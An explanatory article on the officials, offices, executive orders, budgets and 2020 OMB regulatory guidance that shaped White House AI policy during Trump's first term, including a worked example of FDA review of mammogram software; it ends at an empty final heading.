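# White House AI leadership in the first Trump administration, 2017–2021

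## The officials and the offices they held

During Donald Trump's first term as president, from 2017 to January 2021, a small group of White House officials set the United States government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Kratsios ran technology policy. Kelvin Droegemeier, a weather scientist, headed the White House science office from 2019. Lynne Parker, a roboticist, was responsible for AI in that office, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, coordinated policy as a member of the president's senior staff. Their work included a summit with companies in May 2018, an executive order in February 2019 that launched the American AI Initiative, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance in 2020 on how agencies should approach regulating private AI, and an executive order in December 2020 on the civilian government's own use of AI.

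Congress did not pass its first broad statute on AI until January 2021, in the last weeks of the term. Until then, almost everything rested on the president's power to direct the executive branch. None of the four could give an agency an order while in a White House post. They could draft policies and argue for them, but someone with more authority had to sign them.

### The offices

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates federal research policy. Congress created it in 1976, three years after Richard Nixon abolished an earlier White House science office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), the director's duties are to advise the president wherever science bears on national policy, judge the quality of the federal research effort, and help with research budgets.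 The director has no direct authority over agencies.

The director also does not control agency budgets. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and issues binding instructions to agencies. Each year OSTP and OMB set research priorities together. Agencies then send their proposals to OMB and negotiate with it, and the president and the OMB director make the final decisions. OMB also houses the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant draft regulations before agencies publish them. An agency that ignores OMB may therefore have its budget or next regulation held up, whereas ignoring OSTP loses it some goodwill.

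OSTP was also small. On 30 April 2019 it had 58 people, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Only 23 were political appointees or career staff, the groups that OSTP generally pays itself, and another 23 were on loan from other agencies. The president requested $5.0 million for the whole office for 2020.

The chief technology officer of the United States (US CTO) works inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Barack Obama introduced the title in 2009 and funded it through OSTP. Under Trump, it went to OSTP's associate director for technology, a position that requires Senate confirmation. The title brings prestige and access to the technology industry, but its holder has no authority over any agency.

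The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Bill Clinton established by executive order in 1993, coordinates work between agencies. It is formally a cabinet-level body chaired by the president, but the Congressional Research Service found that it rarely meets with the president or cabinet members present, and that OSTP staff do the work with lower-ranking agency staff. The council has no appropriation of its own, so participating agencies fund it ($18.4 million in 2017). Under Trump it had six standing committees and, from May 2018, a Select Committee on AI for senior research officials. Some experts have complained that the council has too little authority over the agencies it is supposed to coordinate, which is relevant when a White House document assigns a task to the Select Committee.

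### Orders, memoranda and statutes

The officials had two instruments within reach, the executive order and the OMB memorandum. Both are weaker than a statute, in different ways.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | What money it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, private companies included | Congress, by a new statute; the courts, if it is unconstitutional | Can authorize spending, though an appropriations act must still supply the cash |
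| Executive order | Officials and agencies of the executive branch | The sitting president; the courts, if it is unlawful | None |
| OMB memorandum | The agencies within its scope | OMB or the president | None |

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes that power as an accepted, inherent part of the presidency, with a legal effect that varies from case to case. Orders can have the force of law inside the government, but they "usually affect private individuals only indirectly," according to a 1957 House committee quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. So a president cannot use an order to impose a new safety rule on a software company, but can tell a regulator how to use the powers that Congress has already given it.

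An executive order needs no approval from Congress. Courts can strike one down, and Congress can legislate over one that rests on powers it delegated, so the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order* slightly overstates the case when it says that only a sitting president may overturn one. It also notes that Congress can make an order hard to carry out by withholding funds, which matters more for AI policy. A president who orders agencies to put AI research first is asking them to rearrange budgets that Congress has fixed, so they have to spend less on something else.

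An OMB memorandum ranks a step below an executive order. The OMB director signs it, often to fill in the details of an order, and a later director can withdraw it with another memorandum. Agencies take it seriously because OMB also reviews their budget requests.

### Michael Kratsios and the empty science office

Kratsios studied politics at Princeton and then worked in finance, mostly for the investor Peter Thiel, one of Trump's few prominent supporters in Silicon Valley. He was chief financial officer of Thiel's fund Clarium Capital and later Thiel's chief of staff. After the 2016 election Thiel brought him onto Trump's transition team, and in March 2017 Kratsios became deputy US CTO.

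Kratsios was deputy US CTO, but the CTO post was vacant. OSTP also had no director until January 2019, the longest vacancy since the office opened. Ted Wackler was acting director, but Kratsios was the office's only political appointee and ran it in practice. In August 2017, he and the OMB director, Mick Mulvaney, issued the administration's memorandum on research priorities. Kratsios had a politics degree and had been in government for five months, and he was standing in for the president's science adviser, who normally signs such documents as OSTP director.

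Critics complained that the administration was neglecting the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and that nobody with scientific training was in charge. Jacqueline Alemany of CBS News reported in November 2017, in *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town*, that OSTP's staff had fallen from 135 to 45. The complaint about AI came to a head in February 2018, when Cade Metz published *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* in the New York Times. China's government had issued a national AI plan in July 2017, aiming to lead the world by 2030. The United States had the stronger companies and universities, but the new administration had no comparable plan.

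The administration answered the charge of neglect piecemeal. In November 2017, Kratsios told the Wall Street Journal that he hoped to hire fifteen people. The following February, an unnamed official told E&E News that a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Wackler and their colleague Rachael Leonard was running OSTP. This was a weak answer, since it conceded that the office had no director. The administration had somewhat more to point to on AI. Its National Security Strategy of December 2017 listed AI among the technologies the country should prioritize, though this mention fell far short of a program. Kratsios gave a fuller answer at the summit in May 2018.

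OSTP's staff had only partly recovered by April 2019, when it numbered 58. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the outside panel that advises presidents on science, still had no members in October 2019. But vacancies at OSTP were not unique to Trump's first term. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, listed "persistent vacancies" in its Senate-confirmed posts as a current issue for Congress, and Joe Biden left the US CTO post unfilled for four years. On AI, the thin staffing may have helped Kratsios, who had few rivals for the subject within the office. But it also slowed the work, and the administration spent more than a year without an AI policy that outsiders could recognize as one.

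Trump announced Kratsios as his choice for US CTO in March 2019, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition on 1 August. By then he had been doing much of the job for two years, and the 2019 order was six months old. He led the American AI Initiative under that order and argued for it in public. In a Wired op-ed that year, he wrote that "few industries are more important than AI" and that the government had to act so that innovation brought "excitement rather than uncertainty."

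In July 2020 he became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering while remaining US CTO. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s science adviser pick pivots agenda’s focus away from climate*, he now oversaw the Space Development Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon and has funded AI work since the 1960s. He had coordinated other people's programs at the White House, but for the administration's last six months he also supervised agencies with their own programs and budgets.

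### Kelvin Droegemeier

Droegemeier came from the University of Oklahoma, where he was an atmospheric scientist and vice president for research. Trump nominated him on 1 August 2018. The Senate confirmed him on 2 January 2019, and he took office on 11 January, which ended the vacancy and placed a working scientist above Kratsios.

Presidents often give the OSTP director a second title, assistant to the president for science and technology, which needs no Senate vote and tends to bring more access to the president. Obama's director, John Holdren, held both titles, but Droegemeier was only OSTP director. The difference mattered because the executive order behind the NSTC puts the assistant to the president in charge of managing the council and does not list the OSTP director as a member. OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that Droegemeier managed the council anyway and also co-chaired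 PCAST, which had no other members at the time.

The Select Committee on AI was part of a council that Droegemeier managed, but his personal influence on AI policy is harder to identify. Trump signed the 2019 order one month after Droegemeier arrived, too soon for him to have shaped much of it, and Kratsios, nominally his subordinate, remained in charge of AI. The two men oversaw a G7 meeting on AI in May 2020. Droegemeier's job covered all of federal science, including ocean mapping, fusion energy and AI.

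### Lynne Parker

Parker was the only one of the four with a career in AI. She wrote her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on getting robots of different kinds to cooperate, spent several years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and became a professor at the University of Tennessee. She had also worked in government before, as director of the National Science Foundation's division of information and intelligent systems, which funds university research on AI, according to *Lynne Parker*, her biography on the AI site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

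She joined OSTP in 2018 as assistant director for AI and later also became deputy US CTO. Neither post required Senate confirmation or gave her authority over an agency. She was formally on loan from her university throughout, an arrangement OSTP relies on for many of its staff. Her job was to supply the technical knowledge her superiors lacked and to explain the resulting policy to other governments. In June 2020, for example, she published an account of the American AI Initiative on the OECD site. She had the most formal responsibility at the very end of the administration, when she became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021.

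### Chris Liddell

Liddell, who was born in New Zealand, had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and then of General Motors. He joined the White House in January 2017 as an assistant to the president responsible for strategic initiatives. His technology work at first had little to do with AI. He directed the American Technology Council, which Trump set up by executive order in May 2017 to modernize the government's aging computer systems. That June, the council brought the heads of several large technology companies to the White House.

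In March 2018 Liddell became deputy chief of staff for policy coordination. The post has no statutory powers and does not require Senate confirmation. A deputy chief of staff's influence comes from managing how departments settle their differences before a proposal reaches the president. An AI order that affected the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and a dozen regulators needed someone to do that, and OSTP, with its small staff and a director outside the inner circle, was badly placed to do it alone. It is difficult to judge how much of the wording of the AI orders Liddell shaped. He mattered more as a sponsor of the subject who worked a few doors from the president.

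### After January 2021

Liddell was the administration's candidate for secretary-general of the OECD when the term ended in January 2021, and he withdrew that month. He later wrote a book on how presidents should prepare for office. Droegemeier went back to the University of Oklahoma.

Parker was the only member of the group who continued the work under Biden, running the National AI Initiative Office until she resigned in August 2022. In December 2024, Trump chose her as executive director of PCAST, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. She returned to OSTP in January 2025 as principal deputy director, the second-ranking post, and left that August, shortly after the administration published its AI Action Plan. In a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*, she wrote that she had come back to help the office "hit the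 ground running" and was now "returning to retirement."

In March 2021 Kratsios joined Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and he soon became its managing director. He worked on technology policy for Trump's second transition, and in December 2024 Trump picked him to lead OSTP. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25. Some experts objected that he was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate. Unlike Droegemeier, he also received the title of assistant to the president, and he used both titles when he testified to a House committee in July 2026. He was still director on 2 November 2026, when Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, disputed his claims that science is slowing down and that private money should play a larger part in it.

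Kratsios has a higher rank than in the first term but seems to have a smaller share of AI policy. The White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page still credits the OSTP director with leading its efforts on AI. From the start of the second term, however, Trump had a separate AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, whom Kratsios was to advise, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024). Sacks later stepped back. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named the commerce and treasury secretaries among the people running AI policy, but not Kratsios. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, AI czar, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

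## The May 2018 summit and the American AI Initiative

On 10 May 2018, three months after the New York Times called the White House silent on AI, Kratsios hosted a one-day summit there, Artificial Intelligence for American Industry. In a speech, he set out the administration's approach and announced a committee of research officials to coordinate federal work. Nine months later, Trump signed the 2019 order, which gave the committee a program to coordinate.

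### The summit

More than 100 senior officials, university experts, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders attended the summit, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in its *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). OSTP did not mention any unions, consumer groups or civil liberties organizations. Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018) reports that eight universities and 38 companies sent representatives, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Ford and United Airlines. The White House closed the event to the press, according to O'Brien's Associated Press article *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* (2018), so most of what outsiders know about it comes from OSTP.

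The guests split into groups to discuss research, the workforce and regulatory barriers. They also met by industry (food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, finance, health care, transportation) to compare how they were using AI. OSTP's notes on these sessions are brief and do not record who held which view. The paragraph on regulation opens with the claim that burdensome rules do not stop innovation but "just move it overseas." Kratsios made nearly the same point in his speech, so it is unclear whether the claim came from the guests or from him.

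Kratsios spent much of the speech on what the government would not do. It would not "dictate what is researched and developed" in the private sector, and it was not "in the business of conquering imaginary beasts." He argued that the government had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off, and that AI was still in its infancy. Most of its benefits and challenges were unknown, he said, but that was "no excuse for preemptive government intervention." The aviation comparison supports delaying regulation but doesn't rule it out, since Congress began regulating aviation in 1926. Kratsios did not explain what kind of evidence would justify regulating AI.

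Kratsios was more willing to have the government act on jobs. He said that some displacement of workers was "inevitable" and that the country could not sit idle, hoping the market would fix it. O'Brien pointed out that a year earlier the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had dismissed the same worry as "not even on my radar screen." The administration had already announced most of the remedies Kratsios listed, such as apprenticeships and at least $200 million a year in grants for science and computing education. He also said that researchers would benefit from wider access to federal laboratories and data.

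Reactions were friendly but impatient. Dean Garfield, who led a trade association of technology companies, described the White House's attention to AI as "better late than never." Ian Buck, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia who attended the summit, wanted more money for university research, for which he saw "simply no replacement" (Vanian, 2018, *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). Kratsios had told the guests that the 2019 budget request contained significant increases for AI and high-performance computing, but he announced no new funding program.

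### The Select Committee on AI

He announced the Select Committee on AI. Its charter, which OSTP printed with the summit summary, made OSTP, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA co-chairs. The other members were the officials in charge of research at the Defense and Energy departments, the Commerce under secretary responsible for technical standards, and the director of the intelligence agencies' research arm. The National Security Council, OMB and the federal chief information officer's staff within OMB sent representatives.

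The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities, help agencies plan AI research together, encourage partnerships with universities and companies, and find federal data and computing power that outside researchers could use. It would also direct an existing subcommittee of federal AI specialists. Its charter ran until 31 December 2020.

These were the right people to coordinate research, because most of them ran large research programs. But regulators could join only if the co-chairs invited them, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Transportation Department, which were already dealing with AI in medical devices and cars. This became awkward in 2019, when Trump gave the co-chairs a say over which regulators had duties under his order.

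### What the 2019 order required

Trump signed the order on 11 February 2019. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), begins with five principles for what it calls the American AI Initiative. The United States must:

- drive technological breakthroughs in AI;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and using AI safely;
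- train workers to develop and apply it;
- foster public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy;
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from rivals.

The order then sets six objectives for agencies, which cover much the same ground. Agencies were to sustain investment in research, give researchers better access to federal data and computing, reduce barriers to the use of AI, shape technical standards, train researchers and users, and carry out a plan to protect the country's advantage. The later sections assign tasks to meet these aims. OMB had to write a memorandum on regulation, and the other main assignments were as follows.

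| Subject | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Agencies that perform or fund AI research | Treat AI as a priority, budget for it and report the spending | Every year |
| Federal data | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models to open up or improve | 12 May 2019 |
| Federal data | OMB | Update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | 11 June 2019 |
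| Federal data | All agencies | Consider how to improve the data that AI researchers wanted most | 10 August 2019 |
| Computing | Four departments, NASA and the NSF | Give AI work priority on their most powerful computers | None |
| Computing | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | Advise the president on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | 10 August 2019 |
| Technical standards | Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Publish a plan for federal work on AI standards | 10 August 2019 |
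| Workforce | Select Committee | Recommend steps on AI education and training | 12 May 2019 |
| Workforce | Agencies that award educational grants | Make AI a priority within existing fellowship and service programs | Report every year |
| Protection of technology | National security adviser, with the OSTP director | Give the president an action plan | 11 June 2019 |

Nearly all the deadlines in the executive order were for producing documents. The wording was softer where agencies had to change what they did. They had to "consider" AI a priority, or favor AI projects on their computers "to the extent appropriate." The plan for protecting technology was the strongest requirement, because agencies had to carry it out once the president approved it. But the White House could classify the entire plan, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge.

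The order also had two gaps, one of which concerned the agencies it covered. It applied to agencies that research AI, use it, award educational grants or regulate it, "as determined by the co-chairs" of the Select Committee. But it did not list those agencies, set a deadline for listing them or require the list to be published. An agency could therefore not be sure which duties it had until the co-chairs, who were officials at OSTP, the NSF and DARPA, decided.

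The order's other weakness was its definition of AI. Section 9 defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI," followed by examples such as core techniques, prototypes and data sets. This is circular, since a reader must already know what AI is to identify the investments. The definition is somewhat useful in the section on budgets, where an accountant can see from it that data sets and infrastructure count as well as algorithms. It makes little sense elsewhere, because the order also dealt with the regulation of products such as a private company's medical software, which is not a federal investment.

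### A priority without new money

The budget section built on the memorandum on research priorities that OSTP and OMB already sent to agencies each year. Agency heads had to consider AI's priority when drafting their budget proposals, and then set aside an amount "appropriate for this prioritization." After the president's budget went to Congress, each agency had to send its plans to OMB and OSTP. Within 90 days of receiving its appropriation, it had to identify the programs that would benefit and estimate what it would spend on each.

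These reports went through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which has coordinated federal computing research since 1991 and sends Congress a yearly budget supplement. The order set no minimum amount, growth target or penalty, and all of it was "subject to the availability of appropriations." The only pressure on agencies came from OMB, which would now see each agency's AI figures every year.

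Critics focused on the order's lack of new funding. Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that other countries were investing much more aggressively (O'Brien, 2019, *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*). Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told Federal News Network that the White House should "do more than reprogram existing funds" and ask Congress for significant increases. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution wondered whether the order had "any teeth." The American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) was less critical, suggesting that the country might be spending the right total on research but dividing it badly among fields, in which case shifting money toward AI would be the right remedy.

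The administration answered that Congress appropriates money. That is true, but it does not answer Castro, because a president can ask Congress for more, and Trump did not ask for much in his next budget. He sent it to Congress a month after the order, probably too soon for the order to have shaped it. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) shows a request for core AI research only 1.6 percent above the previous year's estimate. For computing research as a whole, he requested a 3.5 percent cut.

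The same supplement contained the first government-wide total for AI research, which NITRD compiled because of the order. No comparable request exists for 2019. The figures below exclude the Defense Department and DARPA, which did not publish theirs, so they may omit a large part of federal AI research.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Spent or enacted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No comparable figure | 1,114.6 (spent) |
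| 2020 | 973.5 | 1,118.3 (enacted) |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 | About 1,500 (enacted) |

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) lists the figures for 2019 spending, 2020 appropriations and the 2021 request. The total barely changed in 2020, the first full fiscal year after the order, largely because the Energy Department's agency for funding high-risk projects reported $170.2 million of AI research in 2019 and none in 2020. Without that agency, the total rose by about 18 percent. Congress also provided $145 million more than the president had requested for 2020, although some of this gap probably reflects better counting. For example, the Agricultural Research Service does not appear in the first table, but a year later it reported $18.1 million of AI research for 2019.

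The 2021 request was a large increase, 34 percent above what Congress had enacted. The administration advertised a rise of 54 percent, which compares the request with the low one of the year before. The NSF's share would rise from $509.7 million to $831.2 million, and the share of the Agriculture Department's grant-making institute would triple to $111.7 million. These two increases together exceed the whole net rise, so the other agencies combined would have had slightly less than before.

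The same budget would have cut computing research as a whole by about 2 percent, so the new priority came partly at the expense of neighboring fields. Droegemeier suggested that companies and universities could do more in lower-priority areas, according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY2022*. Congress largely agreed to the AI spending. Civilian agencies received about $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, FedScoop reported.

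With the 2021 budget, the White House also promised to double civilian research spending on AI and quantum information science by 2022. In August 2020, OSTP said it was on track, according to AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). Doubling even the low 2020 request for AI would have taken about $1.95 billion, but the Biden administration asked for $1.7 billion for 2022.

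It is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened without the order, since Congress and the NSF were also very interested in AI. The order's clearest effect on budgets was that the government began to publish a total. The priorities memorandum has also survived. In September 2025, Kratsios and the OMB director, Russell Vought, put AI and quantum computing at the top of research priorities for 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

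### Standards, institutes and the one-year report

NIST published its standards plan in August 2019, as the order required. Technical standards are shared specifications and test methods. Companies usually adopt them voluntarily, and private or international bodies often write them, so the plan had to cover where the government most needed AI standards, which standards bodies agencies should join, and what hindered American leadership in those bodies. It imposed no requirements on companies. The plan was among the easiest of the order's assignments to complete, because NIST already did this kind of work and needed no other agency to change its behavior.

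The National AI Research Institutes were a more tangible result. Each is a partnership, usually led by a university, that works on one broad problem in AI or on its use in a field such as farming. The NSF leads the program and other agencies contribute. In August 2020 the NSF and the Agriculture Department announced the first seven institutes, with about $20 million for each over five years. The 2021 budget request included money for more of them. The program has continued through two changes of administration, but its budget fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD.

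In February 2020, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a one-year progress report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). OSTP's announcement listed a call for record research investment, a proposed framework for regulation and the standards plan among the year's milestones, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020). ExecutiveGov also noted an updated research strategy and a federal data strategy, which OMB had released the previous December. This was a respectable output for an office of OSTP's size, but most of it was plans and proposals, and the record investment was still a request to Congress.

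### The National AI Initiative Act and its office

On 1 January 2021, Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act, the main statute to come out of the Trump administration's AI initiative. The Act gave the initiative a firmer basis than an executive order. It was one division of the annual defense authorization bill, which Trump had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto.

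The Act put a coordinated federal AI initiative into statute, along with the research institutes and the yearly reporting of AI research budgets. It also created an advisory committee of outside experts and corrected the definition of AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Trump adopted this wording in his January 2025 AI order.

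The Act also provided for the National AI Initiative Office, which OSTP launched that month with Parker as director. The office gave the Select Committee technical and administrative support, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). The committee had needed to be renewed because its original charter expired the day before the Act became law. The office also helped produce the yearly budget supplement, which now also covered the institutes.

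It is unclear what has happened to the office since then. Its name was still on the cover of the budget supplement in November 2024, as the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) shows. It is missing from the cover of the next edition, the council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which came out in May 2026 with Kratsios as the council's chair. That edition still serves as the annual report the Act requires, and it lists a $2.8 billion request for AI research in 2026, which now includes defense agencies. Its list of abbreviations includes the Act but not the office. Trump's January 2025 order also did not mention the office, and it assigned three White House advisers to draft a national AI plan. The office may have closed, merged into another part of OSTP or lost its staff.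 The White House can leave it empty, but only Congress can repeal the section that created it.

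## The 2020 guidance on regulating private AI

In section 6 of the 2019 order, Trump gave OMB 180 days to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI. Kratsios had argued against early regulation at the 2018 summit, and OMB now had to turn that position into instructions regulators could apply to actual products. OMB issued its guidance, Memorandum M-21-06, on 17 November 2020. In it, OMB told regulators what to weigh before writing a rule and asked them for plans, but placed no duties on companies.

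### A late memorandum

The order, as published in the Federal Register, required OMB to work on the memorandum with OSTP and the two White House councils for domestic and economic policy. The memorandum had to guide agencies' regulatory and other approaches to AI and consider how to reduce barriers to its use. OMB also had to publish a draft for comment. Regulators then had 180 days from the final version to review their powers over AI and send OMB a plan.

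The first deadline passed on 10 August 2019 without a draft. The following January, OMB released a draft by Russell Vought, then its acting director, titled *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) described the launch, at the CES consumer electronics show, as "highly orchestrated." OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) gave the public until 13 March to respond.

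Business groups responded favorably to the draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) thanked the administration for its leadership on AI, and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wrote that its members strongly supported a federal framework "that spurs innovation." Levey (2020), writing for the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, focused on two of the draft's ten principles, including the one on fairness.

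Vought signed the final guidance fifteen months after the order's deadline and two weeks after Trump lost the election. The agency plans were due on 17 May 2021, four months into Joe Biden's term, so they would go to his administration rather than to the officials who had designed them.

The final version kept the draft's structure and all ten principles, but OMB made several changes of substance.

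| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final guidance, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | Expressly outside the scope | No express exclusion, though the focus is still on narrow AI |
| Independent regulators | No mention | Within the scope |
| AI that lowers risk | Compare it with the system it would replace | The same comparison, plus a presumption that rules should permit it |
| Explaining AI | Disclosure may include telling people when AI is in use | Disclosure can also help laypeople understand an application and experts trace a decision |
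| Training data | Must be good enough for the intended use | No such sentence |
| Foreign rules | Seek "consistent" approaches | Seek "compatible" approaches and avoid needless divergence from trading partners |
| Agency plans | Send to OMB | Send to OMB and post online |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* described "a slight shift towards possible regulations." Some of OMB's changes in the final text support this reading. OMB added public health, safety and security to the risks that agencies must assess, and acknowledged that privacy might need new rules. But it also added that rules should not impose mandates that would harm innovation, and that an agency proposing a rule should show a clear public need for it.

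The guidance included independent regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission. This was bolder than it looks, because presidents had traditionally not required these agencies to submit draft rules to OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations. Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* (2020) connected the change with a recent push by Republican senators for OMB to review such rules. However, the guidance did not create that review, so OMB could send the commission instructions but had little means of enforcing them.

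### What a regulator had to do

The guidance covers AI that people and companies outside the federal government develop and use. OMB adopted a definition of AI that Congress had enacted in 2018, avoiding the circular one in the 2019 order. It then focused the guidance on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn from data to perform specialized tasks. The draft had dismissed general AI, which could work across many fields at or above human level, as "more theoretical."

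The ten principles overlap a good deal. They are easier to follow when grouped by the decision they are meant to inform.

| Decision | Principles | What OMB asked of the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| How to make the rule | Public participation; scientific integrity and information quality; interagency coordination | Hear the public throughout, use good evidence and be open about its limits, consult other affected agencies |
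| Whether to have a rule, and how strict | Risk assessment and management; benefits and costs; flexibility | Accept some risk, seek the greatest net benefit, set performance goals and leave the technical design to companies |
| What to protect | Public trust; fairness and non-discrimination; disclosure and transparency; safety and security | Consider privacy, discrimination, people's ability to make informed choices, and attacks on or with AI |

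Before regulating, an agency had to decide that a federal rule was necessary, and Appendix A of the guidance explains how. The agency should define the problem and check whether existing federal, state or local rules already deal with it, or whether private parties might. It should then say what justifies government action, such as a market failure or a threat to civil liberties, and estimate the costs and benefits of each option, in dollars where possible. Most of this was ordinary practice for major regulations, and OMB cited executive orders going back to 1993.

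Under the guidance, a regulator should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, including the errors of the existing system, and should also count what would be lost by not using the AI. Agencies had to avoid holding AI to "an impossibly high standard." If an application reduces risk overall, regulations "presumably should permit" it.

An agency that found no need for a rule could do nothing, or choose among softer measures:

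- publish guidance for its sector, especially where companies were unsure what the law required;
- grant waivers or run pilot programs, and collect data from them;
- rely on technical standards that private bodies had agreed;
- promote voluntary frameworks, for example for managing risk.

OMB required agencies that relied on the private sector's work to make sure they did not help established companies keep out new ones.

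In a short passage on state law, Vought told agencies that they could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws that prevented a national market. He said they should consider not acting where a uniform national standard was not essential. Agencies can override state law only with authority from Congress, so Vought was inviting them to use powers they already had. This also gave them a reason to regulate, because agencies usually displace a state rule by issuing a federal one.

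Appendix A also warns that when people delegate decisions to AI, the AI's pursuit of its goals may diverge from the "underlying or original human intent" and cause harm. AI researchers call this the alignment problem, and OMB had included it in the January draft too. OMB concluded that existing ways of handling risk remain relevant because delegating decisions to people carries some of the same dangers. For high-risk applications, it said agencies should consider backup systems, limits on what the AI can do when it fails, and ways to detect and repair errors. OMB did not explain how an agency might test whether a system's goals had diverged.

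### An example: software that reads mammograms

A company that sells hospitals software for marking likely tumors on mammograms might want to retrain it every few months on new scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would then have to decide whether such updates need a new rule. The agency was working on this kind of problem in 2020.

The guidance applies because the software does one specialized task and a private company makes it. It would not cover a federal veterans' hospital's decision to use the software. The FDA would first state the problem, which is that an update could make an approved product worse. It would then check whether its medical device rules, state law or the company's own testing already addressed this.

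The next step is to compare how many tumors radiologists miss with and without the software. Suppose they miss 15 in every 100 working alone and 10 with the software. A rule that kept the product off the market until it missed none would leave five more tumors in every 100 undetected. On these invented figures, the presumption favors the software. But under the guidance, the FDA should also check whether the type of error changes. The software might lead to biopsies for many more healthy women, or most of the tumors it misses might be in one ethnic group, and the overall miss rate would not show either problem.

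The FDA would then consider alternatives to a rule. It could publish advice on testing updates, or run a pilot in a few hospitals, which would also supply error data for any later rule. If it still wanted a rule, the guidance would favor requiring each new version to find at least as many tumors as the last on a fixed set of scans, rather than prescribing the algorithm. The agency would publish its estimate of costs and benefits and take comments. OIRA would let other interested agencies respond too if it considered the rule significant. If some states had their own requirements for updates, the FDA would also consider whether hospitals needed a single national standard.

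The method suits medicine because doctors usually learn who had cancer. It is harder to apply to software that screens job applicants, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Few employers can say how much their human recruiters discriminate. OMB recognized that AI could reduce human bias or introduce its own, but a regulator without a measured baseline can't show which is happening. It may struggle to prove that a rule is necessary, even if the harm is real.

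### The agency plans

OMB supplied a template with five parts. Each agency had to list:

1. the statutes that authorize it to regulate AI;
2. the information it already collects about private AI;
3. the AI applications within its powers that deserve priority;
4. the existing rules and procedures that hold AI back;
5. any regulations on AI that it was planning or considering.

Agencies had to consult outsiders on the third and fourth parts. They also had to post the finished plan on their websites, which would have let companies and the public see where new rules might come from.

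The template had two weaknesses. The order required agencies to review all powers "relevant to applications of AI," but the template covered only statutes that allow regulation "specifically" on AI. Few statutes mention AI, and most of the government's power over it comes from broad laws on subjects such as medical devices, credit and employment. An agency with substantial power over AI could therefore read the template narrowly and report that it had none. The template also had a section for rules that obstruct AI but none for harms that existing rules don't cover.

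Few agencies published a plan, but the idea still had supporters, including people who wanted more regulation. In *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* (June 2024), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged Biden to have agencies complete the inventory of powers that OMB had first requested in 2020 and then work out how to use those powers.

### Did OMB play down the harms?

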